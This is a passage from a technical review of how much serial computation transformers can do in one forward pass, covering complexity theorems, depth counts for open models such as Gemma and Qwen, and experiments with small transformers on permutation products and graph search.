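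When actions have random outcomes, a planner can't solve the two halves of a plan separately and then join them. It can't be sure where the first half will end, so it must weigh the value of every state it might end in, and those values depend on the second half. The best behaviour for the first half changes with those values, and no small table can cover every case. The usual method works backwards from the last step, one step at a time.

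Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 theorem as a reason to expect that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This is reasonable when the prompt describes a new environment, because the theorem assumes that the planner receives the whole environment as input. But a network trained for years on one game can store much of a good policy in its weights. For that case, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that when the planner sees only part of the current state, there is most likely no efficient way to act optimally, even with unlimited computation in advance.

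### Serial work on purpose

Cryptographers sometimes want a calculation that nobody can speed up. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). Solving their puzzle means squaring a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large secret primes.

Squaring 2 repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by n = 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get there faster by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finding that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. Knowing the primes reduces trillions of squarings to a few thousand multiplications, so the person who sets the puzzle can lock a message quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings.

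In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the computer science laboratory at MIT, with a modulus of 2,048 bits and about 79.7 trillion squarings. He expected it to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, announced the solution in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor, at roughly 700,000 squarings a second. A second team, using specially configured chips, was on course to finish in about two months. Fabrot and the second team made each squaring faster, partly by doing the work inside a single multiplication in parallel, but found no way to skip any. The number of dependent steps was therefore a good measure of the work required, but a poor basis for predicting when it would be finished.

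Nobody has proved that the squarings must happen one after another, or even that the problem is P-complete. The puzzle depends on the assumptions that factoring n is too hard and that no parallel shortcut exists without the factors.

Other people may have no quick way to check a claimed answer to a time-lock puzzle. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch (2018) defined *Verifiable Delay Functions*, which take a set number of sequential steps to compute but whose outputs anyone can check quickly. They can be used to run a public lottery in which no participant can work out the result early enough to change their own entry.

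Benjamin Wesolowski's method, from the same year, adds a short proof to repeated squaring. Let x be the starting value and y the claimed result of T squarings, so that y should equal x raised to the power 2ᵀ. The checker picks a random prime ℓ. The prover divides 2ᵀ by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, then sends π = x^q. The checker quickly computes r and tests whether π^ℓ × x^r equals y. In the example above, with ℓ = 5, dividing 1,024 by 5 gives 204 with remainder 4. The prover sends 71, the remainder of 2²⁰⁴ on division by 77, and 71⁵ × 2⁴ leaves 16, which matches y. The checker needs only a few multiplications however large T is.

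### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important machine-learning problems are of this kind. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems requires more serial computation, not only more parallel computation. They call a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside the class NC, which they refer to as TC. This is a stricter condition than being unsolvable by constant-depth circuits. The five-object product is in NC, and they describe it as serial only in a weaker, logarithmic sense.

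Cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering have all been described as inherently serial. The support for this varies. For the first two, it is the theorems above, which assume that NC is smaller than P and concern the hardest cases.

The argument about mechanics also applies to video. A model that tracks the position and speed of every object can produce the next frame with little computation. If an object passes behind a wall and the model stops tracking it, the model has to work through everything that has happened since the last reliable sighting. This serial work is needed because the model didn't store the object's position and speed, so better memory would remove much of it.

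Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove a new theorem about decisions, using circuits made of alternating AND and OR gates. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in such a circuit is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. In the environment Liu and colleagues construct, an agent must choose between such a circuit and a plain chain of gates of known length, and its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it can select that outputs 1. A good agent's choice therefore shows which of the two has the deeper such gate. Offering it chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in parallel gives an estimate of this depth for the circuit. If the agent's decision rule could be computed quickly in parallel, so could this estimate, which the 1988 result rules out unless NC equals P.

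Therefore, for any parallel decision rule and any fraction, however small, some environment exists in which the rule earns less than that fraction of the best reward. However, the paper notes that a long serial training process could find a good policy and compress it into a network that runs quickly, and that in some applications very bad results may not matter if they are rare.

The case for mathematics is the weakest. The paper compares school word problems to arithmetic circuits, whose evaluation is P-complete in general. But questions that resemble a P-complete problem may include only its easy cases. The problems in GSM8K, which the paper cites, take two to eight steps each, and a result about inputs of unlimited length does not show that eight steps are too many. The paper also suggests that a problem is probably serial if it has an obvious step-by-step method in which each step is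 quick and depends on the ones before. Rule 90 and the product of permutations both have such a method, but both are in NC.

The paper cites experiments by other groups. In one, networks learned to control a simulated humanoid, and a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096, despite having roughly a hundredth as many weights. This is good evidence that depth was useful, but it does not show that the task is inherently serial, because both networks have a fixed depth and extra layers may also make a good policy easier to learn.

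### Why many denoising steps may add no depth

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also prove a limit on diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, running the same network each time on the output of the previous step. The theorem shows that if a well-trained diffusion model built on a TC0 network can solve a problem with high probability, even with unlimited steps, then constant-depth circuits can solve it too. Running the steps in series therefore does not let such a model solve problems that require serial computation.

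The simplest case is a question with one right answer. Training in effect teaches the network to estimate the clean output from a noisy version of it, so a perfect network must produce that answer in its first pass, from pure noise.

For imperfect networks, the proof uses an existing bound on how far a diffusion model's output is from the correct distribution after T steps. The distance is at most a constant times

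d(log T)³/T + ε√(log T),

where d is the dimension of the set of possible answers and ε is the network's average error. If d stays fixed as questions get longer, and ε is small enough, then some fixed T brings the chance of a wrong answer below one half. A fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network still has constant depth. To remove the randomness, the proof runs many copies with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. With a number of copies proportional to the length of the question, some choice of seeds gives the right answer to every question of that length, although finding those seeds could take exponential time.

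The theorem does not cover a model whose output grows with the problem, such as a text diffusion model that writes out its working. It also does not cover a badly trained network, or one that uses the steps for something other than removing noise, which could in principle carry out any computation. The paper notes that diffusion language models gave similar results with 32 steps and with 1,024. This fits the theorem, but it isn't clear that text meets the theorem's conditions.

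### Shortcuts that the proofs allow

Rule 110 can be simulated several steps at a time, so the claim by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues that finding a cell requires simulating each step in sequence is false if taken literally. The value of a cell ten steps ahead depends on 21 cells, so a table of 2²¹ entries, about two million, gives it in one lookup. A machine that looks up all the cells in parallel can simulate a million steps in 100,000 rounds. In a longer run of t steps, each lookup can cover a number of steps proportional to log t while the table stays polynomial in t.

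P-completeness also leaves room for larger savings. Even if NC is smaller than P, a P-complete simulation of t steps might take only √t parallel rounds, or a thousand for a million steps. It might also be easy from most starting states that occur in practice. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, stores the futures of blocks of cells it has already processed, so it can skip an enormous number of steps when a pattern repeats.

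Irreducibility has several definitions, which classify some cases differently. Wolfram usually defines it by the number of computation steps. By that standard, computing the product of n permutations of five objects is close to irreducible, because a single processor has to read all n permutations, yet in parallel it takes only log n rounds. Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* instead requires that any method of finding the nth state in effect follow the same path as the simulation. In *Amount of computation*, a note in his book, Wolfram suggests only that the amount of computation might be definable as a quantity of its own, vaguely like entropy.

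The form of the input also matters. P-completeness for Rule 110 concerns arbitrary starting rows, where the answer can depend on 2t + 1 cells. Wolfram points out that if the starting row is always the same, the only input is the number t, which has about log₂ t binary digits. Asking for step one million then takes only 20 binary digits, and an irreducible system would need time exponential in the length of the input. P-completeness does not address this claim, which is about total work.

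### Exact states and coarse questions

People seldom need the exact state of a complicated system. For a tank of gas, they want the pressure, not the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, tested whether cellular automata have simpler descriptions of this kind. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule on the blocks in which one step always matches N steps of the original. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including at least one known to be universal. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

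Rule 146 produces patterns that look disordered, but at least one question about them has a shortcut that can be checked by hand. The rule sets a cell to 1 if the cell and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and to 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can therefore arise only from five 1s in a row, and five only from seven. So three neighbouring cells are all 1 after t steps if and only if the 2t + 3 cells centred on them were all 1 at the start, which a single AND gate with 2t + 3 inputs can test.

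Some questions about Rule 110 can be answered without simulating it. The pattern 01010 never appears in any row after the first, whatever the starting row, because no seven cells produce it. So the answer to "will these five cells read 01010 after a million steps?" is no, although finding the values of those cells is P-complete. This example suggests that a coarse description can be easy because it leaves out everything of interest. A coarse rule for a system helps only if the question is about the quantities that the rule keeps.

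A statistic may also be easy to estimate even when claims about it are hard to prove. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column of Rule 30, starting from a single 1. One is whether 0 and 1 appear equally often in the long run, and another is whether finding the nth value takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. Long runs suggest that the two values are about equally common, which is enough to estimate confidently the share of 1s in a stretch that nobody has computed. This does not help predict any single value, since a guess would be right about half the time.

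Planning has a similar gap between exact and approximate answers. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and their co-authors proved that finding an exactly optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete when the number of remaining steps, H, is written in binary, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time method. But if a reward's weight shrinks by a fixed factor with each step of delay, *Solving H-Horizon Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* gives a polynomial-time method for finding a policy as close to optimal as desired. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 100 steps away has less than 0.003% of its full weight, so a planner loses very little by ignoring anything later.

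Approximation does not always make a problem easier, however. Even roughly estimating the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in a Boolean circuit is P-complete. The average behavior of billiard balls can also be hard to estimate, because a table could hold a circuit whose final output releases thousands more balls. The average number of balls in motion would then depend on the exact result of the whole computation.

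## How far the proofs reach for models of real size

The proofs about a single pass concern prompts that grow without limit. A deployed model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, perhaps 128,000 tokens, so it can receive only finitely many. A large enough lookup table can answer any finite set of questions in constant depth, so proving that transformers lie inside TC0 does not rule out any task for a particular model. A limit that applies to that model has to give numbers for the depth and width that a task of a given length needs.

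A single pass probably cannot compute the five-object product for arbitrarily long sequences, but the tree method needs only 17 rounds for 128,000 permutations. If each layer did one round, a network of 28 layers would have 11 to spare and could handle up to 2²⁸ permutations, about 268 million. The same goes for any problem whose required depth grows with log n, because the logarithm of a realistic prompt length is smaller than the number of layers in a large model. On real prompts, only problems that need far more than log n rounds can exceed the depth of a single pass.

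### The bound of Chen, Peng and Wu with real numbers

The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu on chained functions does give numbers. It guarantees failure when Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where Hdp is the number of bits that one layer's attention can bring to one position. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved this for the prompt length n in several open models. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads that produce vectors of 128 numbers, at 16 bits per number. That makes 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344 bits, and failure is certain only from

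n = 57,344^(2¹¹²) ≈ 10^(10^34.4) tokens.

The exponent 2¹¹² is about 5.2 × 10³³, so n has about 2.5 × 10³⁴ digits, while the length of a thousand-token prompt has four. For Qwen-2.5-32B, with 64 layers and 81,920 bits, the threshold rises to about 10^(10^77.8). No one could ever run a model on inputs this long, so the bound excludes nothing in practice.

Using the proof directly gives a tighter bound than the short formula, but doesn't help much. Chen and colleagues' hard prompts begin with the longest function, and each later function is far shorter than the one before, so every additional layer raises the required length to roughly the eighth power. With the parameters in the proof, a network of 28 layers and 57,344 bits needs a prompt of about 10^(6 × 10²⁷) tokens. Even for a single layer, the short formula requires 10⁷⁶ tokens.

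Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved a much tighter bound for one layer. A single layer the size of those in Qwen-2.5-7B must get some two-list questions wrong once each list has about 4,700 entries, and lists that long fit in an ordinary prompt. But this bound applies only to one-layer networks, which nobody deploys, and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers.

None of this shows that a 28-layer model can chain 28 functions in one pass. A better proof might lower the threshold a lot, and training might not find the necessary weights even if they exist. Kurtulush treats the theorem as identifying a real bottleneck and hypothesises that this bottleneck governs failures on ordinary prompts. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't cover prompts of that size, so evidence has to come from measuring what models do.

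### Counting the longest chain of gates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid asymptotic statements by counting the operations in a specific model. Their circuits use numbers of the same fixed precision and two kinds of gate, each with a depth of 1. One kind applies a function to a single number. The other combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, so a sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

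A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has an opaque serial depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a function, which gives a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a function, which adds 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, which adds 3.

For Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with 26 layers, the same rules give the following count for one of the 22 layers whose attention covers only the latest 512 tokens:

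| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Four steps that rescale the vector (normalisation) | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward part | 28 |
| Adding each part's result to the running vector | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

The other four layers attend to the whole prompt and each have a depth of 181 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and producing the output add 48. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. For Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the total is 11,662. Prompt length makes little difference, as doubling it adds only 20 to the larger model's total.

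These totals are upper bounds, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function, and there is no practical way to find that circuit. Finding a shallower circuit would lower the bound. Their automatic calculator gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28% more than the count by hand, because it misses simplifications such as merging a final addition into a longer sum.

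Comparisons between models can therefore mislead. The calculator gave 4,096 for a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth, but their mixture-of-experts example had 28 layers and a 512-token prompt, while Gemma had 48 layers and the full prompt length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same calculator and found the opposite order in the Gemma 4 family, with 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31B model. Part of that gap may come from how the code is written.

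A gate also does much less than a step of reasoning. In the layer above, nearly half of the depth is rescaling, including another 14 levels inside attention. Looking up the profession of John's mother takes two layers, or more than 300 levels by the count for Gemma 3 1B. A ceiling of 4,490 levels is compatible with a few dozen dependent lookups.

If a task needs more dependent operations than the ceiling allows, a single pass cannot do it. Rivest's time-lock puzzle, with its 79.7 trillion squarings, exceeds Gemma 3 27B's ceiling by a factor of billions, provided that no shortcut exists. But nobody can prove how much depth a natural problem in P requires, so there is no proven requirement to compare with the ceiling.

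### Growth across open models

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a variant of the measure. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. Outputs count as readable only if their tokens come from the vocabulary that the model learned in its initial training on human-readable material, and if later training is not designed to turn them into a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore leaves the measured depth unchanged, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model, but it ignores some changes that matter to someone reading the model's reasoning.

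Under these rules the ceiling for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. One gate can now multiply two numbers by their weights and add the results, and the first level of a sum can take in four 16-bit numbers per gate. Much of the rescaling also runs alongside other work. A layer with a 512-token window costs 73 instead of 169, although the network is exactly the same. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

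depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the length of the prompt, and both logarithms are rounded up. Qwen-2.5-7B, with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, comes to about 28 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,296 for a prompt of 131,072 tokens.

Across open models, they found that depth has grown roughly as the 0.26th power of the number of weights active per token, so a model with 16 times as many active weights is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it between data and weights in the standard proportion, depth would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that writes its reasoning in ordinary tokens had a depth above 17,000.

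Two models are well above the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 levels. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure a flaw in their definition. They take the increase in Kimi-K3 more seriously, which occurs because some of its layers pass a running state along the text. The depth of closed models is not public. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

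Recurrent and latent designs change the count much more. A model that feeds its last vector back in for a thousand hidden steps has a thousand times the depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a block of text over many steps, passes both tokens and vectors from one step to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between steps, which is 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the ceiling is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger ceiling assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but in practice the model uses 12 to 16. Engels and colleagues also found that the model did as well on benchmarks when they reduced the vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position, though many of those tokens were hard to interpret.

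### How much of the depth models use

Whether trained models use the depth they have is a separate question. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, so researchers can investigate this by measuring how much each layer contributes, or by skipping a layer and seeing what changes.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did both, mainly with the open model Llama 3.1 70B and ten school word problems from GSM8K. The layers' contributions, relative to the size of the running vector, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed what later layers computed much less than skipping one in the first half did. It also had almost no effect on later tokens, although it affected the current token just as strongly. Csordás and colleagues conclude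 that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and does not produce partial results for other layers to build on.

They also tested whether harder questions use more layers. On competition mathematics problems of rising difficulty, and on questions that chain more facts together, the average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same. In an arithmetic example with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector for one token at a time with an uninformative average. Every token in the sum mattered until about the middle of the network and not after. If the model had worked through the sum in order, the later numbers should have stayed important for longer.

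Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers that do substantial work stays about the same as models get larger. That share did not rise significantly in models trained to reproduce a reasoning model's output, or on harder tasks. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measures the vectors between layers, and its results suggest that most layers do not build more abstract features out of earlier ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes early layers as guessing common words and later layers as correcting those guesses to fit the context. But it found some variation with the task, as the first token of an answer several tokens long needed more layers than the rest.

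This does not mean that late layers can be removed without loss. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored better after controlling for other measures of scale. They also cite work in which removing half of a network's layers barely changed its score on a general knowledge test but made it worse at mathematics.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that some of the earlier tests were too coarse because they averaged over every token of a written answer, and most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. A model that writes out its steps also has less need to do several of them in one pass. The researchers instead used short family stories that end in a single missing word, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the answer is "grandson". Each story contained a chain of two to ten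 relationships, with 100 stories for each length. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights.

One test read off the token each layer would produce if the network stopped there. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer whatever the length of the chain. In four of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. A second test replaced one relationship in a story and then restored the original vector at a single layer and position, to see where the information was at that layer. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer.

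Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, and the final answers were often poor. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories in its middle layers but only 10% at the output, where it often produced a blank, perhaps because the prompts lacked the format it was trained on. Even a network that used its depth well might show only a small effect here. A partial chain of relatives usually reduces to a single word such as "nephew", so a network could combine relationships in pairs, taking four rounds for ten relationships and one round for two. The hardest stories may therefore need only three more layers of serial computation than the easiest.

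The pattern was clearer when Curth and colleagues trained models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the stories. When they allowed the training to damage the models' general language ability, the models used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easy stories. When the training preserved that ability, the models started combining information in earlier layers but did not reach plausible answers any earlier on easy stories. At least in these small models, some of the depth went unused because of what they had been trained to do, and training on a serial task made them use more of it.

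## Small transformers trained on tasks of known serial length

Measuring how many dependent steps fit into one pass is hard in large language models, because nobody knows how many steps an ordinary question needs or which similar questions appeared in training. Researchers therefore also train small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. They choose the number of dependent steps, generate as many examples as they like, and in a few cases know the best score a shallow method can reach. *Ceiling of a Task* combines such experiments with proofs about average accuracy, which the worst-case results do not determine.

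### Three degrees of seriality

The paper's definition of the ceiling first fixes the depth of the circuits and the power of n that limits their size, and only then lets the input length n grow. The order matters, because at any single length a large enough lookup table would score 100%. The ceiling then gives three grades of task:

- An inherently serial task may still have a ceiling close to 100%, because the term concerns only the worst case.
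- A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 100% by a fixed margin, so every shallow method fails on a fixed share of long inputs.
- A task is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing, apart from a margin that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

Multiplying permutations of five objects can fall into any of these grades, depending on how the inputs are drawn. If nearly every sequence has at most three permutations that change anything, a shallow circuit can find those and multiply them, so the task is only inherently serial. If the sequences are random and use all 120 permutations, the task is average-case serial, because no shallow circuit can exceed the 1/60 accuracy that comes from knowing whether the product is odd or even. If the sequences are random and use only the 60 even permutations (the group A5), the product is always even, so parity doesn't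 help and the task is maximally serial.

The claim about A5 rests on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1. The proof turns a circuit that beats chance on random sequences into one that is right on every sequence. Take any sequence g₁, …, gₙ, draw random even permutations h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. Neighbouring h's cancel, so the new product is h₀⁻¹(g₁…gₙ)hₙ, and multiplying by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right recovers the original. The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was, so the circuit has the same small advantage on every input. Many copies can run in parallel with fresh random permutations, and majority gates can count their answers to identify the right one. These steps take constant depth, so such a circuit would put an NC1-complete problem in TC0.

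The paper assumes that every shallow circuit family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. This is stronger than the usual conjecture, which implies failure only at infinitely many lengths and gives the same ceiling at those lengths. No conjecture is needed for parity, which is maximally serial for transformers with a constant number of bits per number by a theorem of Johan Håstad.

### Erasing the written steps

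The paper's necessity theorem concerns a transformer whose written reasoning is replaced, before it answers, with text that does not depend on that reasoning, such as filler tokens or the question repeated. By the theorem, the transformer's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. The transformer computes its answer in a single pass over the question and the replacement text. Since a shallow procedure produced that text, the whole computation from question to answer is shallow.

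Two further theorems follow from the same idea. The first limits how closely a shallow procedure can imitate the model's reasoning. The model's accuracy above the ceiling is at most the average distance between the real and imitated reasoning, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions with nothing in common. If a model is right 90% of the time on long A5 products, its reasoning must therefore be at a distance of at least about 0.88 from anything a shallow procedure could write. The second theorem shows that the model does all the serial work while writing the reasoning. Once the reasoning is finished, the model needs only one more pass to answer, so a shallow circuit can read the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

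These theorems give upper limits on accuracy. They do not imply that accuracy must fall when the limit is 100%, and they apply to a particular network only at lengths beyond what its fixed depth can handle.

### Products of up to 128 permutations

The researchers tested this on transformers with two, four or eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each even permutation was one token, and each test used 10,000 new random sequences. Networks that learned to write the running product after every permutation reached 1.000 accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

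The same happened after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Networks trained this way on 32 permutations scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their written steps and at most 0.019 without them.

The theorem explains only part of this drop. Accuracy fell to chance even for eight permutations, which a four-layer network trained to answer directly can multiply in one pass. The networks that wrote their steps had learned to get the answer only from those steps.

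A second group of networks had to answer in a single pass. Training gave them the correct running product at every position, which is far more guidance than the final answer alone. The researchers then measured how far along the sequence a network's running product stayed at least 90% accurate.

| Layers | Accuracy without written steps | Permutations tracked in one pass | Reach of a tree that multiplies in pairs |
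|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collapses at length 16 | About 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Collapses at length 64 | About 30 | 16 |
| 8 | Still 0.886 at length 64 | About 110 | 256 |

The reach grew roughly as twice the square of the number of layers, with each doubling of the layers multiplying it by a little under four. If it had grown exponentially at the rate seen between two and four layers, eight layers would have tracked about 420 permutations. The shallower networks did better than a tree that multiplies permutations in pairs, so their layers must have combined more than two at once, but the eight-layer networks did worse than that tree.

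Three points are too few to establish a growth law, and the last is the least certain. Training runs at length 256 were too short to be reliable, so 110 is close to the longest length the experiment could measure, and the average at length 64 (0.886) is already below the 90% threshold.

Longer training does not seem to remove the limit for very shallow networks. In a separate experiment with all 120 permutations, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer for up to 40 times the usual number of steps. The model still scored about 10% on 12 permutations and no better than chance on 16 or more, and the last doubling of training did not improve its accuracy.

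*Ceiling of a Task* also trained four-layer networks to write only every second or fourth running product, or even fewer. These networks all stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every product succeeded. The paper takes this as evidence that written reasoning has to grow with the input, but the number of products written also grows with the input when a network writes only half of them. Four layers can clearly multiply two permutations into a running product, since they can track about 30 permutations without any writing, so training must have failed to find a solution that exists.

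### A shallow solution that training missed

The clearest example of such a failure comes from the group A4 × Z5, which also has 60 elements but a ceiling of 100%. Each element pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, and multiplying two elements adds their numbers. Each even permutation combines one of three rotations of the first three objects with one of four "double swaps", which swap the objects within each of two pairs or leave all four in place.

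A network can find the product in a fixed number of layers. One layer adds up the rotations before each position, modulo 3. Moving a double swap past a rotation turns it into another double swap, and the running total determines which one. Double swaps can go in any order and two of the same kind cancel, so a later layer only has to find whether each kind occurs an odd or even number of times. Groups that break down into order-independent pieces in this way are called solvable.

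| Task on random sequences | Guessing | Ceiling | Result at length 128 without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| All permutations of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The networks trained on A4 × Z5 learned the part that needs only counting. At lengths 64 and 128, they found the total rotation and the number modulo 5 with at least 99.9% accuracy. Their accuracy on the full product was 24.9% to 25.1%, the rate expected from guessing among the four double swaps. They never learned the extra step of identifying the double swap, although a constant-depth circuit can do it. A researcher who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that A4 × Z5 needs serial computation.

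Training could fail on easier tasks too. Networks trained only on the final answer stayed at chance on all four groups and could not even add eight numbers modulo 60. Parity networks trained on the running answers succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and stayed at 50% accuracy in the other three.

Training can be slow even when it finds a parallel method. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) describes small networks that count by adding up all the tokens at once. Those trained to count up to 500 were still improving after 20 million steps.

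### Searching a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained transformers to search graphs made of points joined by one-way links, with no loops. Each question listed the links in random order, with a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

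The choice of training graphs was crucial. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and longer lookaheads are exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million random graphs did badly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included such cases. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs that offered no easy clues and spread the lookahead evenly from 1 to 20. The same architecture trained on these graphs was almost perfect on every type of test graph. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

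To find out how the successful networks worked, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that the vector for each point came to hold the set of points reachable from it, and that each layer merged these sets. If point 1 can reach point 3 and point 3 can reach point 5, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. The number of steps covered can double with each layer, as the theory of logarithmic depth predicts, so six layers are enough for 64 steps. This method accounted for almost all of the successful networks' answers, and the analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The networks did not always merge the largest sets available, because they had more layers than the training graphs required. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on 12 steps failed beyond 14.

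With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of 14 training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum number of points in the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 31 points, making the network wider did not reliably reduce the training needed. Writing out the search reduced the depth needed, since three layers were enough to predict each step, but the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

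Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, though they add that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard cases, might change this. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The networks they tested had more than enough layers for the longest searches but had difficulty learning the method. Results on graphs of a few dozen points are weak evidence about whether much larger networks would fail in the same way.

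In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), networks had to learn a graph's links from separate training examples, rather than from the prompt, and then infer which points were connected. The researchers varied network size, the amount of data and training compute for graphs of different shapes, and as the title indicates, success depended on the shape.

### Depth and the length of a school problem

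A model that writes out its reasoning still needs depth within each pass, because it has to decide what to write next. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with computer-generated school math problems. Each problem listed, in random order, how quantities depended on one another, and asked for one of them. Arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy. The training solutions included every necessary step and no others. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the solution calculates X and Y and leaves out E.

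The researchers trained the networks on solutions of up to 21 operations and tested them on solutions of up to 32. The table compares two of the networks. The deeper one has about half as many weights as the shallower one.

| Network | Question after the problem: 21 operations | 32 operations | Question before the problem: 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, vectors of 1,920 numbers | 71.7% | 27.3% | 92.1% | 53.2% |
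| 20 layers, vectors of 576 numbers | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 86.5% |

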